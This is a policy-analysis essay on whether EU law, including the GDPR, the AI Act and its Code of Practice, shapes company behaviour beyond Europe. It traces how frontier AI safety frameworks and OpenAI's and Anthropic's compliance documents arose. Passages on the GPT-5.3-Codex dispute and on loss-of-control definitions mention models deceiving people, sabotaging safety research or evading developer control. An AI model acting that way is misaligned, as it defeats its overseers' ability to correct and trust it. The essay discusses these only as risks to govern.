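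Outsiders can rarely see what a company does with personal data, so Frankenreiter studied what companies said they would do. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017, about six months before the GDPR took effect, to October 2019, about seventeen months after. He compared the texts by computer, coded some of them by hand, and interviewed privacy professionals informally for context.

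A large share of American online services changed their policies after the GDPR, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide. Most of the companies that revised their policies to meet the GDPR took active steps to limit at least some of the new protections to people in the EU. A clause that excludes Americans is strong evidence that a company considered the question and decided separate treatment was worth the trouble, rather than just being slow to update its American policy.

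Frankenreiter also doubts that cost explains why a few companies extended EU privacy protections worldwide. He suggests they may have wanted good publicity or a brand known for privacy.

Other researchers reached a result that looks like the opposite. They hand-coded the privacy policies on companies' US-facing and EU-facing websites and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both, which they considered consistent with companies avoiding the cost of two standards. But one policy can contain a section that applies only to people in the EU, so a company that shows the same text on both websites may still give its American and EU users different rights. This may explain part of the disagreement, though the two samples also differ.

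### What websites did with visitors' data

A website may not do what its privacy policy says, so a second kind of study measures what websites do. When someone opens a news site, the page usually tells the browser to fetch material from other companies' servers, such as adverts and tools that count visitors. Each of these third-party requests can pass information about the visitor to the company that receives it. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked these requests on more than 110,000 websites, from 12 months before the GDPR took effect until 6 months after.

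The websites substantially reduced their contact with outside providers, and so did websites that the GDPR did not legally bind. The reductions were especially large among less popular websites and for requests that collected personal data. This appears to be the kind of spillover that Frankenreiter found to be rare.

A law can affect websites that it does not bind. For example, an owner who is unsure whether the law applies may comply to be safe, or an advertising network may change its product for all its customers at once. Some of the websites counted as unbound may also have had legal duties. In a column for VoxEU, the same team describes "extraterritorial" websites as ones without an EU-based top-level domain (the last part of a web address, such as .de or .fr). But a .com website can have customers in Paris and fall under the GDPR because of them. If the unbound group included any such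 websites, part of the apparent spillover is ordinary compliance.

A general trend away from trackers, rather than the GDPR, could also explain the reductions on websites the law doesn't bind. In that case, these websites are a fair comparison group for the ones it does bind. If the GDPR caused the reductions, however, comparing the two groups understates the law's effect.

The timing of the reductions can help show which explanation is right. A sharp fall in the weeks around May 2018 would point to the GDPR, and a steady decline over the whole 18 months would point to a trend. Even a sharp fall might not last, and Peukert and colleagues describe their results as short-run changes.

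The findings on policies and on requests can both be true. Removing a tracker from a website usually removes it for every visitor, and keeping it for Americans alone takes extra work. But a company must spend time or money each time someone uses a right to obtain or erase data, and it may face legal trouble if it promises that right and fails to honour it. Companies therefore have a reason to offer such rights only where the law requires them. The GDPR could have led a website to share less data about its American visitors without giving them any new rights.

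### The 96 companies behind the headline

The largest sample for the AI Act comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analyzed 2,973 companies. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) presented the analysis as evidence that the Act was shaping practices well beyond the EU. The main figure was that 47% of the companies citing the Act were based outside the EU.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) describes the dataset. It counts 2,972 companies and reports only that "nearly half" of those citing the Act operate outside the EU. The Foundation built the dataset by having a language model search each company's public documents, such as annual reports and AI policies, for explicit statements about how the company governs AI. People spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries.

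The 47% is a share of a share of a share:

| | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole sample** | | 2,972 |
| **Say they follow a formal AI governance framework** | 13% of the sample | about 386 |
| **Cite the AI Act as that framework** | 53% of those | about 205 |
| **Are based outside the EU** | 47% of those | about 96 |

Ninety-six companies are about 3% of the sample. The published percentages are rounded, so the exact number could be from about 91 to 102.

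The result depends heavily on the 13%, but Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give 28.7% in one place. Their figures for individual sectors show that this must be a mistake. The share of companies with a framework was 34.4% in communication services, 26.6% in information technology, 24.1% in finance, 9.7% among industrial companies and 2.9% in energy. For the whole sample to reach 28.7%, the remaining sectors would have to average about 38%, but most were below 15%. Their figures on AI strategies also support the lower number, since 43.7% of companies reported a strategy and around 27% of those followed a framework, which comes to about 12% of the sample.

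The 47% also looks less impressive because most of the sampled companies are based outside the EU. Only 676 of the 2,972 are in European countries other than the UK, and that group can include companies from non-EU countries such as Switzerland, so at least 77% of the sample is based outside the EU. If location made no difference to whether a company cited the Act, about 77% of the citing companies would be from outside the EU, not 47%.

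About 109 of at most 676 EU companies cite the AI Act, or at least 16%. Outside the EU, about 96 of at least 2,296 companies do, or roughly 4% at most. EU companies are therefore at least about four times as likely to cite the Act. We would expect this difference if companies mainly cite laws that apply to them or their customers, with perhaps a modest effect on other companies.

According to Euronews, the Foundation cautioned that the effect is not yet widespread. The 3% probably overstates how common these citations are among companies in general, because the Foundation gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, favoured companies with a high market value and many employees, and added some that investors had nominated. Larger companies were more likely to have an AI strategy: 60% of the largest had one, compared with 33% of the smallest.

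The Act is nevertheless far ahead of the other named frameworks. Among companies that follow a framework, 53% cite the Act, 12% cite the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and 10% cite international technical standards. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies appear to treat the Act as a "gold standard", and that they are more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. But the NIST framework is voluntary, whereas many companies that cite the Act must obey it, so the gap between the two may reflect legal obligation more than admiration for the Act.

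### Why a citation is weak evidence of change

Suppose a Japanese manufacturer's annual report says that the company manages AI in line with the EU AI Act. The company may have rewritten its procedures to comply, its lawyers may have found that nothing needed to change, or its communications staff may have thought the sentence would reassure investors. The dataset would record the same citation in each case.

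A citation shows that the company knows about the Act and thinks its readers will care. It is weak evidence that the company changed its practices, because a company that changed nothing could easily cite the Act too.

The dataset also covers only one round, the project's pilot year, so it cannot support a before-and-after comparison or difference-in-differences. Later rounds could show whether companies that began citing the Act also began doing other things, such as assessing their AI systems for risks to human rights.

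The first round suggests that companies say much more publicly about AI than they do in practice. Forty per cent of companies reported that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Just 2.7%, or about 80 companies, reported a formal registry of the AI models they use. Even if all 80 cite the Act, at least 125 of the roughly 205 companies that cite it do not publicly report a registry. A company without a registry may struggle to tell which of its systems the Act covers.

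These figures can understate how much companies changed, whereas citation counts can overstate it. The Foundation recorded "insufficient information" where a company's documents were unclear or incomplete, so some companies may have registries they have never mentioned in public.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times, makes a similar distinction. It treats the Foundation's analysis as a sign that the Act is already having effects around the world, but adds that "influence is not the same as impact" and that the real test is whether people affected by AI can challenge harmful results and hold someone accountable.

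### Why a foreign headquarters does not put a company beyond the Act

The location of a company's headquarters does not show whether the Act applies to it, so the 47% does not support Euronews's statement that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. *Artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the Act also covers companies in non-EU countries if people use the output of their AI systems in the EU. A Texas company whose software ranks job applicants for an employer in Madrid can have duties under the Act even if it has no office in Europe.

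The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO make the same point in their own report. They add that companies in supply chains linked to the EU often meet the Act's requirements from the start, to avoid costly changes later and keep access to the EU market.

The 96 companies are therefore probably a mixture. Some must comply because they sell or use AI systems in the EU. Others may have no duty of their own but supply European customers that ask for compliance, and the rest may follow the Act by choice. Only companies that go beyond their own legal duties are evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, so these citations provide at most 96 examples, and possibly far fewer. The effect itself could reach more companies, because a company can copy EU rules without mentioning them.

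A citation also does not show where a company applies the rules. An American bank that must follow the Act for borrowers in Frankfurt could cite it in the same words in its annual report whether or not it gives borrowers in Ohio the same protections. To find out, a researcher would need to compare how the bank treats customers in the two places, much as Frankenreiter compared what websites promised to Europeans and Americans.

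Most of the Act's duties for ordinary businesses had also not taken effect when the Foundation gathered its data. Loyens & Loeff expect the vast majority of the Act's obligations, including those for most high-risk systems, to apply only in 2027 and 2028. A company that cited the Act in 2025 may have been preparing early, which would be an effect of the Act. It may also have claimed alignment because this was easy to do before any regulator could check its compliance.

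### From thousands of companies to a dozen

Few of the Foundation's companies resemble a frontier developer. The sample includes 338 materials companies and 328 utilities, and most of the Foundation's questions concern how businesses use AI rather than how they build it. Selecting companies by stock market value would also normally exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both privately held in 2025. Frontier developers also have different duties under the Act. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether OpenAI changed its tests from whether a mining company cites the Act.

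The GDPR studies are more useful, but their averages may not apply to frontier developers. Most American websites did not extend EU protections to everyone, but Google and Facebook announced that they would. Google is now a frontier developer, and several of its AI competitors are similarly large and prominent. Well-known companies may be more willing to apply one standard everywhere, whether for publicity or to protect their brands.

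But large companies do not always apply one standard worldwide. After the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs how platforms moderate content, some American companies redesigned only their EU services, according to the Brussels Times article. The GDPR studies therefore provide no firm starting estimate of how likely a frontier developer is to apply EU rules worldwide, and are at most a reason not to assume that it will.

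The gap between promises and behaviour does apply to AI developers too. A safety framework, like a privacy policy, is a text that a company can revise quickly and cheaply. The tests it runs before a launch are more like the third-party requests, because both are things a company does. A study of frameworks alone can therefore miss changes in the tests.

Frankenreiter also points out that one law is not always stricter than another on every point. Two laws are "nested" if obeying the stricter one means obeying the other. Otherwise, the strictest standard is a combination of the two. The Code and SB 53 are not nested, because developers report confidentially to a regulator under the Code and publicly under SB 53. A developer that wants a single worldwide procedure must combine them, so the result will look partly European and partly Californian even if the company only wanted to save money.

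The most useful method to borrow is probably to compare what one company offers users in different places. A researcher can check whether ChatGPT or Gemini gives a user in France a warning, a setting or a way to complain that a user in Texas does not get. If only the French user gets it, and no other local rule requires it, EU law is a likely cause, and the company has limited the change to the EU. If both get it, the company may have applied an EU rule outside the EU, or it may have wanted the feature anyway.

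Comparing what users see inside and outside the EU doesn't work for most of what the Code's safety chapter requires, because a developer usually writes one framework and tests one model for all countries. A French user and a Texan user would see no difference even if the EU had caused every word of the framework. It is better to compare these documents with what the same company wrote before the EU rules existed.

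## Safety frameworks that came before the EU rules

Frontier developers published most of their safety frameworks before the EU began requiring them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, almost two years before the EU duties began. But the EU was writing its rules over the same period, so companies could already expect some regulation.

| | Companies | EU |
|---|---|---|
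| **June–July 2023** | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | The European Parliament adds general-purpose AI to its draft of the AI Act |
| **September 2023** | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| **December 2023** | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Negotiators reach a deal on the Act |
| **March 2024** | | Parliament passes the Act |
| **May 2024** | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | |
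| **August 2024** | | The Act takes effect |
| **November 2024** | | Drafters publish the first version of the Code |
| **February 2025** | Amazon, xAI and others publish frameworks around the Paris summit | |
| **July–August 2025** | | The Commission publishes the final Code, and the duties begin |

### How one company's policy became a common promise

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote its safety policy with METR, which tests frontier models. METR published a general proposal for such policies later the same month.

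A framework of this kind is a set of conditional promises. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree build a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. The researcher Holden Karnofsky calls these promises "if-then commitments". According to Zhang and colleagues, he argued that companies could make them without agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive, and that voluntary versions could be prototypes for later regulation.

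OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own. In the Seoul commitments, many companies then promised to publish a framework and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments drew inspiration from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025).

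MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that signatories were expected to share their frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February. Amazon's framework is dated 9 February and xAI's first draft 10 February, according to the framework versions that Zhu (2026) collected at the Oxford Internet Institute for *Silent Revision*. An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes eleven published frameworks. This version probably dates from before April 2025, because it includes the beta version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced that month.

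These dates fit the Seoul deadline almost to the day but fit the EU timetable less well, because in February 2025 the Code was still in draft and the legal duties would not apply for another six months.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

Twenty companies have now made the Seoul commitments, and Zhang and colleagues found that eight of them had not published a framework. METR gives the details:

- **Nothing published:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
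- **Something else published:** IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks from frontier models.

The other twelve developers have each published a safety framework. Nvidia was the last to join METR's list, and was on it by December 2025. No other developer had published a framework by September 2026, when Zhu still counted twelve. By then the EU duties had applied for a year and California's SB 53 for eight months.

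The count shows that companies published frameworks mostly for reasons other than these two laws. The laws may still have affected whether companies adopted frameworks. Most of the eight remaining companies are probably below SB 53's thresholds, and under the Code, companies submit the framework confidentially and publish only a summary, in some cases. Mistral, which has signed the Code, could have a complete framework on file with the AI Office.

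Exposure to EU law also does not explain which companies published. Mistral, the only Seoul signatory with its headquarters in the EU, is one of the eight that did not. Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi both published, although their main markets are elsewhere, as did Magic, a small American company that builds coding models. Nvidia, the late arrival, has not signed the Code.

However, the Seoul commitments were not enough on their own to make companies publish safety frameworks. Three Chinese companies (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) made the same promise as OpenAI, and none has kept it. The companies that did publish must have had another reason, such as a reputation for safety to protect or competitors that had already published.

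### How well companies kept an earlier promise

The White House had obtained a broader set of eight commitments from fifteen companies in 2023. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting models against theft. Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that they met each indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored zero on an indicator if the search found no public evidence, even if it was keeping the commitment without disclosing it.

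The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies.

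The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. The six highest scorers have all published safety frameworks. Companies that sign early and score well might therefore have done much of this anyway. The same selection problem affects comparisons between signatories of the Code and other companies.

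Companies can also score high on a commitment that did not change their behavior. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know. The commitment on watermarking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate audio or images and so passed automatically. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each future commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether it changed their behavior.

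The low scores are more informative here than the high ones because they identify practices that many companies had not visibly adopted after a public promise to the US government. If those companies adopt these practices once a law applies, voluntary commitments are a less convincing explanation for the change.

### Which parts of the Code had precedents

A safety framework can predate the Code and still lack much of what the Code requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security part of the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, which describe individual models. For most of the measures in that part, it quotes relevant passages from at least five companies.

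This makes it unlikely that the drafters invented most of the Code. But five companies out of more than a dozen can still be a minority, and a relevant passage may promise less than the Code demands. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows more precisely what was common. It divides frameworks into nine elements and sets company clauses beside passages from the Code and SB 53. The first edition, from August 2024, had already found these elements in the three policies it studied, almost a year before the final Code. By December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine, and the other companies had adopted them unevenly:

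| Element of the framework | How many of the nine other companies include it |
|---|---|
| **Safeguards on models in use** | 9 |
| **Internal or external oversight** | 9 |
| **A process for updating the framework** | 9 |
| **Protection of model weights** | 8 |
| **Thresholds for dangerous capabilities** | 6 |
| **Conditions for halting deployment** | 6 |
| **A timetable for evaluations** | 6 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 5 |
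| **Tests designed to bring out a model's full capability** | 4 |

Some of the Code's other requirements had few precedents. The Code requires signatories to send confidential Model Reports to a regulator, but in the White House study only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with a government. The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of the twelve published frameworks, found that most companies had committed to almost nothing on finding previously unknown risks. METR found that only two frameworks covered harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks.

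Even where one company had a practice before the Code, the others might never have adopted it without the Code. At the end of 2024, only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect employees who might steal or leak its models. Suppose five competitors set up similar programmes after a law requires them. Anthropic's programme shows that the practice was feasible and that the law did not cause it at Anthropic. It is little evidence of what the other five would have done without the law, because they could have copied Anthropic earlier and had not. Evaluators therefore have to estimate separately what each company would have done without the law.

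The twelve frameworks suggest that developers often don't adopt good practices that other developers already use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best existing practice on every point would score 54% on their scale, compared with a median score of 18%.

### What the Code and SB 53 took from the companies

Zhang and colleagues say that company frameworks informed the laws in the EU, California and New York. They do not trace individual passages back to those frameworks, but the Code sets tiers of capability, each with its own safeguards, as Anthropic had done in 2023.

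The EU was a party to the Seoul Declaration, which governments adopted at the same summit where companies made their commitments (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The Seoul commitments are therefore an alternative to the EU rules as an explanation for company conduct, and may also be a source of those rules.

The drafters added to what they borrowed, notably by requiring frameworks to include a tier that the company's model has not yet reached and a forecast of when its models will move up a tier. A framework that gains these features after July 2025 is better evidence of EU influence than one that only has tiers.

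Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the safety frameworks that others used as models, so their compliance with the Code is the weakest evidence that EU rules changed what developers do. A change at a company that contributed little to those frameworks, and had few of their elements in place beforehand, would be stronger evidence.

SB 53 has similar origins. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had also written the vetoed SB 1047, which already required a written safety protocol. He introduced that earlier bill in February 2024, before both the Seoul commitments and the final vote on the AI Act. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and public computing resources. Wiener added the duty to publish a framework in July 2025, the same week that the Commission published the Code, and said the change was based on the recommendations of Newsom's expert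 group. His account does not rule out other influences, because he needed the governor's signature and so had good reason to emphasise that source.

The wording of SB 53 suggests that it drew on company practice. In the passage that METR reproduces, a developer must describe how it defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. This wording implies that companies choose their own thresholds, which the law requires them to disclose and follow. The duty to publish on a website also matches the Seoul commitments more closely than it matches the Code. However, SB 53 did not adopt the strongest Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not control.

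SB 53's deadline for reporting safety incidents is the clearest candidate for a borrowing from the EU, though a small one. SB 53 normally gives companies 15 days, whereas SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. The AI Act's rules on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which were law by 2024, also set a general limit of 15 days. California may have taken the number from there, or legislators may have chosen it as a compromise with companies that disliked the shorter deadline.

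On this evidence, the companies, the Seoul commitments and California's earlier bill probably influenced SB 53's framework requirement more than the EU did. Little of what companies do to meet that requirement should therefore count as an indirect effect of EU law.

### How similar clauses spread between companies

Imitation would explain why nine companies adopted so much of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written, and why METR's counts are uneven. All nine have general clauses on oversight and updating, which are easy to copy, but only five say when they would halt development, a commitment that could one day lose them a lead over their competitors.

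The Seoul commitments were modelled on the early frameworks, so a company that set capability thresholds in February 2025 could have been copying OpenAI or following the Seoul commitments, which include setting thresholds. To tell which, we need a clause from the early frameworks that is not in the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat a model's ability to speed up AI research as a danger in itself, because progress could then outrun the safeguards. METR reports that Magic, Microsoft and Amazon also include this risk in their frameworks, although the Seoul commitments contain no fixed list of risks and SB 53 does not name this one. Magic published its policy in 2024, months before any draft of the EU Code of Practice existed, so the Code cannot have been its source. The evidence that Microsoft and Amazon acted independently of the Code is weaker, because both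 published after its first draft listed automated AI research as a risk in November 2024.

Similar wording is another sign that developers may have borrowed from each other's frameworks. OpenAI's first framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, later used the same four levels. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

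Copying between companies does not explain all of these similarities. METR proposed the general idea, helped write the first policy and has since published example frameworks that any developer can adapt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include all of the largest American developers except xAI, has published its own list of components. Professional contacts could have produced the similarities even if no company had looked at a competitor's document. The similarities are evidence that the EU was not the original source, but we cannot tell from them how much came from imitation and how much from shared advisers.

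Imitation can also lower standards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so a safeguard may no longer seem necessary once another company has released a similar model without it. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that when one developer relaxes its standards, others gain a market incentive to follow.

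### The case for an EU effect

Defenders of the EU can reply that companies respond to a law before it applies. Every safety framework came out after June 2023, when the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its draft. OpenAI published its framework in the month negotiators agreed on the Act, and most of the others came out after the Act passed. A company that expected a legal duty lost little by adopting a framework early, and it could hope to influence the details of that duty.

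The White House commitments are direct evidence that companies expected regulation of some kind. As Wang and colleagues note, the companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. But those regulations could have come from several governments. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety tests to the US government, and in 2024 the Labour Party won the British election after promising binding rules for the same companies.

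Anticipation of EU rules is a poor explanation for Anthropic's policy in particular. Anthropic may have expected the EU to regulate it, but it could not have taken the policy's design from the EU. Ritchie and colleagues describe the Parliament's 2023 additions as a duty of transparency towards businesses that build on general-purpose models, and the category of models with systemic risk came later in the negotiations. Capability thresholds with safeguards attached, which Anthropic's policy uses, were METR's idea at that point.

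The argument is stronger for companies that wrote their frameworks after drafts of the Code were available. If they were preparing for the Code, their frameworks should include risks that appeared only in the drafts. The first draft listed persuasion and manipulation, but METR does not find that risk in any of the six frameworks that appeared in early 2025 (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI). This suggests that the six companies were working towards the Paris deadline and paid little attention to the Code's list of risks.

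Nvidia is the exception. METR lists Nvidia's potential frontier risks as cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. The Code's first draft listed all four in similar words, along with loss of control and automated AI research. The overlap on discrimination is especially strong evidence, because few other frontier frameworks mention it. Nvidia probably had the EU text in mind, even though it never signed the Code. This is good evidence about how one company chose its list of risks, but it doesn't show whether the company changed its tests.

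The laws may also preserve frameworks they did not create. Before 2025, a developer that withdrew its framework would have faced only bad publicity, but a large developer that did so now could be fined.

So far, the laws seem to have done more to keep the frameworks in place than to keep the commitments in them from weakening. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks. Of the commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less prominent document. Meta, for example, replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

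The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If we include them, about half of all changes weakened commitments. The coding is also limited because Zhu used language models for both the first pass and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently.

Companies kept weakening their commitments after the laws began to apply. Weakening made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in the six revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 72% in the six completed afterwards. Zhu warns that so few revisions cannot support a causal claim, but the figures are consistent with how the laws work, because a company that finds a promise too burdensome can revise its framework and then comply with the new version. SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days, and the Code requires it to send the AI Office an explanation of the changes,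 but neither requires it to keep the old terms.

Microsoft cited regulation as its reason for loosening one commitment. In its first framework, it promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, and it wrote in the changelog that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The Code allows signatories at most twelve months between assessments of their frameworks, so regulation changed Microsoft's promise by giving it a less demanding standard to match.

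## Compliance documents written for two laws at once

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document, separate from their voluntary safety framework, to show that they meet their legal duties. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Because these documents address legal duties, their wording can reveal more about the influence of particular laws than a voluntary framework can.

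Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced the first of these on 19 December. The post describes the document as Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", but does not mention the EU.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names both laws. It is the company's "frontier AI framework" under SB 53 and, under the Code, the public summary of a longer framework that OpenAI has not published.

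### What the dates show

Both companies committed to the Code well before they published these documents. On 11 July 2025, OpenAI updated *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) to announce that it would sign. Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU duties began on 2 August. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) still listed only the voluntary frameworks for both companies.

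Anthropic then published its compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect. The date clearly suggests that California's law prompted the publication. The California Legislature's text of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models large developers*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A guide by the law firm Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, lists failure to publish one as a possible violation. The Code, by contrast, requires at most a public summary, and only in some cases.

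The publication date is therefore poor evidence of whether the EU influenced what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have given the AI Office a framework in the autumn of 2025 and adapted it for California in December, or it could have written the whole document for California. Either way, outsiders would have first seen it just before 1 January.

OpenAI's publication date is harder to explain by SB 53. The company published its document on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California began to require a framework and 66 days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. So OpenAI must have relied on something else to meet California's requirement in the meantime.

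### OpenAI's framework from January to May 2026

OpenAI seems to have relied on the Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy from 2023. The best evidence comes from a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with this release. The Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that risk level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place.

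In Nolan's account, OpenAI argued that it had followed the Preparedness Framework, rather than that the framework was a voluntary policy with no legal force. The company said that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said it did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

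If the Preparedness Framework already served as OpenAI's framework for SB 53, the law's start date doesn't explain why the company wrote another one in May. The approach of EU enforcement would explain both the month and the document's role as a public summary for the Code. The dispute is another plausible reason, because it showed that when a company's most ambitious policy is also its legally binding one, critics can cite any loose sentence as a violation. OpenAI may also have copied Anthropic, which had separated its two documents five months earlier.

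In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says only that the new document shows how the company's practices align with "emerging legal requirements", and gives SB 53 and the Code as examples. It does not choose between these explanations.

OpenAI had earlier asked California, in a letter of August 2025, to treat developers as compliant with its state requirements if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). The letter is good evidence that the company saw complying twice as a burden, and avoiding that burden is the usual motive behind a de facto Brussels effect. But SB 53 was still a bill at the time, and OpenAI may have asked for EU rules to count in California simply to get a lighter law.

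### Where OpenAI's clauses come from

The content of OpenAI's document is more informative than its date. The table sorts the document's main clauses by their closest source. OpenAI carried some over from its own earlier policy, so they come from neither law.

| Clause in OpenAI's framework | Closest source |
|---|---|
| **Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage from one incident** | SB 53 |
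| **Loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them** | SB 53 |
| **Some internal uses are covered, where a model might get around human oversight** | SB 53 |
| **Publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days** | SB 53 |
| **A decision every six months on whether to update Model Reports** | The Code |
| **No update needed if a model is "similarly safe or safer"** | The Code |
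| **Lighter tests at "trigger points" between full assessments** | The Code |
| **A written case that the risks are acceptable, including when it would stop holding** | The Code |
| **Risk oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland** | The Code |
| **A plan to correct any failure to follow the Code** | The Code |
| **An assessment of the framework at least every 12 months** | Both |
| **Protection of model weights** | Both |
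| **Incident response and reporting** | Both |
| **Upper risk tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons** | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" is the clearest sign of the EU's influence. The phrase is a technical term in the Code, and OpenAI cites the appendix that defines it. The phrase was already a heading in METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document that METR drew mainly from the Code and that any developer could copy. Developers would also not need the exemption under SB 53, because California does not require them to update a report on an unchanged model every six months.

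The 50-death threshold comes just as clearly from California's law. The Code sets no number of deaths, and OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework set a much higher bar. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, summarises the framework's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen California's exact figures independently.

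OpenAI sometimes combines wording from the two laws in a single definition. It describes loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the Code's phrase. It then adds, from SB 53, models that evade the control of their developer or user, and the list of crimes. OpenAI's descriptions of cyber offence and CBRN risks follow the Code closely, including the phrase about lowering "barriers to entry" for malicious actors.

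Anthropic combined the two laws' terms in a similar way. The March 2026 version of its framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, defines systemic risks as "foreseeable and material" risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. The phrase "foreseeable and material" and both figures are from SB 53. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and the description of the most advanced models follows the Commission's explanation of that term.

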